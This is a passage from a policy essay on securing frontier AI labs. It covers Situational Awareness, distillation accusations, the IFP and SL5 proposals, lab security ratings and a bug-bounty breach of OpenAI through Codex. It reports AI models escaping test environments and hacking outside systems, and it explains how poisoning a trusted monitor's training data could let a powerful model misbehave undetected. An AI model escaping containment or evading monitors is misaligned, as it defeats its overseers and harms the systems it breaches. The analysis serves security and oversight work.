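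The essay argues that what governments do depends partly on whether AI is presented as a threat to a nation or to humanity. It cites a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears on dangers such as nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. Sears found that where the great powers failed to deal with such a danger, they had been more concerned with national survival than with humanity's. *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. The critic argues that once governments believe superintelligence will decide which nation survives, they will race even if no real competitor exists, and will not trust each other enough for a joint project or a pause. A country that expects its rival's AI to defeat nuclear deterrence may even strike first.

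Aschenbrenner's reason for hope, that China is not yet fully alert to AGI, strengthens this objection. If he is right, a widely read essay that calls AGI the most powerful weapon ever built could help alert China. And as the critic notes, the United States has less reason to race if China is not alert.

In the comments, one reader agreed with many of Aschenbrenner's empirical claims but disliked how he presented them. Another accepted that he was wrong to call a national security response inevitable, but still thought he was more likely to be right about what to do. A third was starting to agree with Aschenbrenner because political opposition seemed to block any other sensible action. The critic replied that Aschenbrenner's approach was among the worst available and would undermine other kinds of AI governance already under way. The third reader then asked what the alternative was if governments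 would neither cooperate nor pause.

Sears's cases cannot settle the matter, because governments may be most inclined to see a danger as a national contest when they already distrust each other. The framing would then be a result of the rivalry. Events since Aschenbrenner wrote have looked less like an all-out race than he expected. A commenter on *How did Leo do*, a 2026 review of his predictions, observed that the Chinese government was discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to help the domestic manufacturer Huawei. In the summer of 2026, the American and Chinese governments were reportedly planning talks on AI.

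The critic accepts that better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of weights may be useful, and says that ordinary politics could achieve them. A reader can therefore agree with the whole essay and still want labs to guard their models, for instance against terrorists.

### Getting the capability without the theft

A rival may not need to steal anything if it can learn enough by using the product. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is a normal technique. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Google uses it to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger ones, and that academics use it too.

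In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It describes millions of requests to American models since late 2024, many of them through resellers known as "transfer stations" that help customers get around regional restrictions. The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and significantly shortens development, and they think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

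At least one detail in the advisory looks wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. When the White House made a similar accusation in April 2026, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In its memo, the White House said only that the copied models "appear to match" American ones, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

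If the agencies are broadly right, Aschenbrenner misjudged how China would keep up. He thought it would most likely do so through leaked algorithmic secrets, but Chinese companies got much of what they wanted through distillation, which meant sending questions to models that anyone could pay to use and training their own models on the answers. Securing the weights would not have stopped them. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can query, though. If a lab kept an automated researcher for its own use, rivals would have to steal the weights or the methods, so the objection does not apply to the scenario Aschenbrenner feared most.

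Open-weight models raise a similar difficulty. Aschenbrenner expected them to fall far behind, and *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts this prediction as his clearest mistake. Many of the best Chinese models are free to download, and American companies use them. Someone who steals a leading model therefore gains only the months until a comparable one can be downloaded for free. That may not be worth the trouble for a criminal who can wait, but in an intelligence explosion those months are the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect.

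### Did the secrets leak?

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Chinese companies did have important methods by then. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason through problems step by step. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that it competed with leading American models on several tests, although public reports suggested that DeepSeek had used about a tenth of the computing power. DeepSeek then published an account of its methods.

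Nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek stole them. RAND's researchers cite reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer, and the three agencies attribute part of R1's success to distillation. DeepSeek's engineers may also have worked out a lot on their own.

The theft that Aschenbrenner described in most detail happened before he made his forecast. American prosecutors had charged a Google engineer with stealing AI code for use in China. According to the indictment, he pasted the code into Apple's Notes program, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a private account. Google did not notice at the time. Secrets can also move through hiring, and Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, offered jobs to almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper.

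Intelligence agencies may know of thefts they have not disclosed. One commenter on *How did Leo do* doubted that the public should expect enough evidence on espionage by now, and the national security experts who advised RAND in 2024 said that most sophisticated state attacks never come to light. The absence of a known case is therefore weak evidence that no theft happened, but it does not support Aschenbrenner's prediction either. He also did not say how anyone could tell a leak from an independent discovery.

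### Keeping the model in

Aschenbrenner also gave a reason for security that does not depend on China. He called it the first line of defence against a misaligned model, and wanted labs to build and test superintelligence on machines with no outside connection. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had got out of test environments meant to isolate them and broken into other organisations' systems, as the Center for AI Safety and ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reported. These incidents are direct evidence for his concern about containment, and they mean that a lab has to design its test environments on the assumption that the model may try to get out.

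## The Institute for Progress proposals, and how secure the labs are now

The Institute for Progress and Aschenbrenner both argue that commercial self-interest will not make AI companies secure enough, and that the government has to make up the difference.

### Why a company may spend too little

Most of the harm from a stolen model could be what economists call an externality, meaning it would fall on people outside the company. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion, and a $1 billion security measure would make the theft five percentage points less likely. On average, the measure would save the developer only $500 million, so a developer that cares about profit wouldn't buy it, even though it would save society $5 billion.

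In 2025 the institute published *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by RAND's Sella Nevo. Nevo gives an extreme example in which a foreign state plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't affect the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little financial reason to look for it.

Competition discourages labs from adopting security measures. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines measures that slow a lab by 10%. A lab that adopted them alone would, after a year, be about five weeks behind a rival that started level. If every American lab adopted them, their order would stay the same. A country with a seven-month lead would lose a little over a month of it each year, assuming its foreign rivals advanced as fast as its own labs had before the slowdown. Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons, since each lab gains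 by skipping measures that the country needs all of them to take. The 10% is only an illustration, and the strictest measures could slow a lab far more.

Nevo's evidence that labs were doing too little came from their published commitments. In 2025 Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is too weak to protect against crime syndicates or insiders. OpenAI made no concrete security commitment even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These commitments are an imperfect guide to what the labs spend on security, because a company may do more than it is willing to commit to in public.

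OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* has since urged governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. A company that feared falling behind would want such a rule because the rule would also bind its rivals. It might also want the rule because smaller competitors could find it harder to meet, so the request is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it.

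The theory also can't establish how much security is enough. Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 would stop any attacker, and if they were right, the shortfall is small.

### Permits in return for security

The institute's first proposal would change what security costs a company. In March 2025, when the US government was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan, IFP (2025) recommended "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build clusters of AI chips that draw at least 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Companies can train models almost anywhere with enough power, so the government could choose places where building is easy. IFP suggested federal land, where local authorities have little control, and the sites of closed coal plants, which already have much of the necessary infrastructure.

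Inside a zone, the government would speed up environmental permits and help finance new kinds of power plant. It would also obtain scarce turbines and transformers through the Defense Production Act, which lets it give urgent orders priority. In return, AI and computing companies would have to commit to protecting their technology against hostile states. A company that accepted the conditions might build faster than one that refused, and IFP hoped this would make strong security "a sensible commercial decision".

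For the most advanced sites, IFP proposed adapting four existing standards:

- CMMC Level 3, the top grade of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors
- FedRAMP High, for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data
- NIST SP 800-171, on protecting sensitive unclassified information in contractors' systems
- FIPS 140-3, on the hardware and software that perform encryption

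IFP acknowledged that these measures would not be enough against the most sophisticated attackers, so it wanted the government to help companies directly with security design, staff screening, monitoring, supply chains, test attacks and hardware research.

The bargain would influence only companies that need the help, since a developer that already has enough power can turn it down. The commitments would also have to cover the model outside the zone, because a company may train it in one place and serve customers from many others. Aschenbrenner insisted that the machines running a finished model need the same protection as those that trained it.

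People who think AI is already advancing too quickly may decide that better security doesn't justify the zones, because the zones would also help companies build the largest AI clusters sooner. IFP regards building them sooner as a benefit in itself.

IFP also asked the Defense Department to build and run a pilot cluster at SL4. It wrote that no AI training data centre had reached that level, though one probably could within a few years with targeted investment. Classified data centres keep secrets well but lack the scale and performance that frontier models need.

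The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, took up part of this. It called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, though these were for military and intelligence use. It also directed agencies to work with leading developers to protect the developers' innovations from hackers and insiders.

### The sprint to SL5

Nevo's proposal is mainly about the time needed to prepare. He wrote that if American security came to depend tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would be years from being able to do it. He proposed a two-to-three-year national programme, led by the White House's National Security Council and the White House science office, with work in five areas.

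Software comes first in his plan because flaws in it account for so many break-ins, and a leading lab's code can run to billions of lines. The NSA and its partners would give labs better techniques for auditing that code. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs without changing what they do. It would also work on formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. According to IFP, verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took five years. IFP hoped that AI would make such proofs practical on a larger scale.

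The hardware work would draw on government methods for making devices resist tampering or for limiting the signals they give off. Some of these methods have never reached commercial chipmakers, and Nevo wanted agencies to license or release them. IFP noted that NVIDIA's latest chips could keep data encrypted during use across a server rack, but not yet robustly enough across a whole cluster. Nevo also wanted the Commerce Department to trace AI hardware from factory to data centre, including the shipping routes where someone could alter it.

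Stricter staff screening might require exceptions to employment law. Nevo pointed to the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. He thought a few people might eventually need special protection, because an enemy could undermine a whole system by coercing one of them.

The facilities would be the most expensive part. After a feasibility study, the Defense or Energy Department would build small prototype facilities that could run models but not do their main training. In an emergency, these could also house a model that was found only after training to need the highest protection. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories.

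The last area is shared operations. Every quarter, teams from the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would stage attacks on important AI systems, using zero-days, physical intrusion and login details like those a rogue employee would have. Labs would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Intelligence agencies would also collect information on plots against AI companies and speed up security clearances so that key staff could read it.

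### Building the tools without using them yet

Nevo proposed that the country develop these tools now and deploy them only if AI becomes important enough to national security, an approach he called optionality. This avoids much of the dispute over whether labs need SL5, because a government can pay for a secure data centre design before anyone settles the question. Public money would also spare any one company the cost of developing the tools alone.

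Nevo's proposal doesn't remove the competitive problem, because the first lab to switch the protections on will still slow down while its rivals carry on. He accepts that a government might later require the tools or pay companies to use them, but he doesn't name a capability that should trigger the change. The Special Compute Zones address this problem more directly, since they reward companies for accepting security measures. The two proposals therefore work better together.

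Both texts argue mainly from national security. They focus on foreign adversaries who might steal, alter or sabotage American technology, and say little about a model that tries to escape its developer. The same defences would hinder such a model, so someone worried mainly about misalignment could also support much of the programme.

### What only a government can do

Aschenbrenner made the stronger claim that no private company could withstand a top-priority state operation alone. He thought companies could probably learn to resist ordinary economic espionage. But an unnamed security expert had told him that even after an all-out private effort, China would probably still be able to steal an AGI's weights if it made this its top priority, and that getting the chance of theft below 10% would more or less take a government project. This is one person's estimate, though RAND also doubted that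 a lab could reach SL5 alone.

Governments have powers that companies lack. They can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison and guard a building like a military base. They also know more about the attackers. In December 2026, Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, argued that AI companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and the government's specialist expertise (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

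Governments also lose secrets. Aschenbrenner admitted that their record was imperfect, and his list of successful state attacks includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) summarises a New York Times report from 4 December 2026 about another suspected breach. American officials suspect that hackers tied to China used an AI tool called Artex to break into systems at several agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. Such cases weaken any argument for handing the weights to the government simply because it would protect them better. A stronger argument is that the government has legal powers and intelligence that a lab can't buy.

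### Ratings at the end of 2026

On the same day, the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts the report, which Reuters could not confirm. Rosen, who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the labs "could do a lot more" and that the law should require them to.

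Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious limitation because SL3 depends on details that an outsider cannot easily find out, such as how many employees can read the weights and whether one person can copy them without a colleague's approval.

In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic said that sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of zero-days were outside the scope of its current safeguards. According to Faisal, it added that no frontier developer could yet protect against these attackers, and that it was investing heavily to be able to do so. SL3 covers insiders, so a lab that cannot stop sophisticated ones probably falls somewhat short of it.

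Even so, the ratings suggest progress. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that labs could barely defend themselves against amateurs, which would put them around SL1. He was arguing for a crash programme and may have exaggerated, but a lab close to SL3 would be much harder to steal from than the ones he described. Attackers have also improved, with help from AI.

The labs also have more worth stealing. In the week of the Financial Times report, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A spy who copied a document describing such a discovery would not need the model that found it.

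### Guarding against spies

Labs have begun to recruit people with intelligence experience. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) drew on another Financial Times investigation, published in November. OpenAI had hired from the CIA and appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security. OpenAI also closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to enter the Superintelligence Lab's building.

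Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing that people using false identities had applied for its jobs, and that it expected more such applicants. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure staff after they joined. New appointments show that labs take the danger more seriously, but outsiders cannot tell from them how many spies the labs would catch.

### In through the help forum

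In July 2026, three researchers in India tested OpenAI's defences more concretely. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, of the small security firm Hacktron AI, used Claude Opus 5, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, to help them break in. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presented the case as a sign of how vulnerable frontier labs are.

According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), the researchers started at OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on another company's software. The forum used a faulty component to process certain uploaded images, so a specially prepared image could make the server run an attacker's commands. A separate flaw in OpenAI's sign-on system then let the researchers move from the forum to the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of active forum members, some of whom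 worked at OpenAI. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's private code repository.

The researchers used that employee's Codex account to propose a harmless change to the code, which showed that they had access. They then stopped without examining the source code and reported the flaws to OpenAI, which paid them $6,500. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems*, they had spent less than $3,000 on AI use.

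Their demonstration reached the code repository, not the model weights, so it is weak evidence of how well OpenAI guards the weights. It is more worrying for the algorithmic secrets in that code. Three specialists with a few thousand dollars are much closer to RAND's opportunistic professionals than to a crime syndicate, and a malicious team could have read what these researchers left alone. The researchers also went through an AI agent that had an employee's permissions, and each connection that makes such an agent more useful also gives intruders another way in.

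The OpenAI models that got out of their test environment and reached Hugging Face in July also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, as OpenAI acknowledged in its policy paper.

### What strict security would cost research

Securing labs against states would restrict both the people who study AI risk and those who build the models. Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. Mehta notes that these measures could slow model development.

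Strict security could hinder safety research more than most other research. Researchers who test whether a model deceives its overseers, or whether a monitor can catch it misbehaving, learn most from the newest and most capable model, and they have to run many experiments on it, often with unusual kinds of access. Fewer of them could use the model, and each might have to wait for approval before starting. Research on a model's internal workings produces large amounts of data that could reveal something about the weights, so the lab might not let the results leave the isolated network. Separate teams would also see less of one another's work.

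Security could slow safety research more than other research, for instance because a lab gives its product teams priority for scarce access. If it slowed all research equally, safety work would be delayed, but its share of overall progress would stay the same. A lab could reduce the risk of an unequal slowdown by reserving access for safety work, but each exception adds another person or system that an attacker might exploit.

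Preventing theft would not stop sabotage. A cap on outgoing data does not protect the large amount of training data a lab brings in, and a saboteur may need to alter only a little of it. If a lab uses a small, trusted model to watch a more powerful one for misbehaviour, an attacker might teach the small model to ignore a particular warning sign by slipping doctored examples into its training data. The powerful model could then pursue any harmful aims it already had without triggering an alarm. If it had none, an attacker might try to change its behaviour directly.

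Sabotage on this scale seems less likely than theft, because a state would usually rather steal a powerful model than cause a catastrophe that could reach its own territory. But a state might still plant a hidden weakness for wartime, as in Nevo's example, and misjudge the consequences. Nevo's plan therefore includes protection against malicious changes. A lab that focused only on preventing theft of its weights would miss this problem.

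The practical details of securing a lab support Aschenbrenner's view that tightening security gradually is less disruptive than a late crackdown. When a lab replaces outside software with its own, the new tools have had few users and probably contain undiscovered flaws. Staff also need time to discover which rules make their work impossible and to propose better ones. A lab that begins early can make these mistakes while a theft would still do limited harm.

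That is also a reason to start using Nevo's tools before an emergency. Labs can store designs and hardware until they are needed, but several thousand employees have to practise new habits. Labs could start with the measures that disturb research least, such as better checks on suppliers and fewer stray copies of the weights, and try the harsher ones on a single project. Partial security would be useful in the meantime. A lab that can keep out everyone except a few powerful states still keeps its model from terrorists, unless one of those states steals the model and then passes it on or has it stolen.
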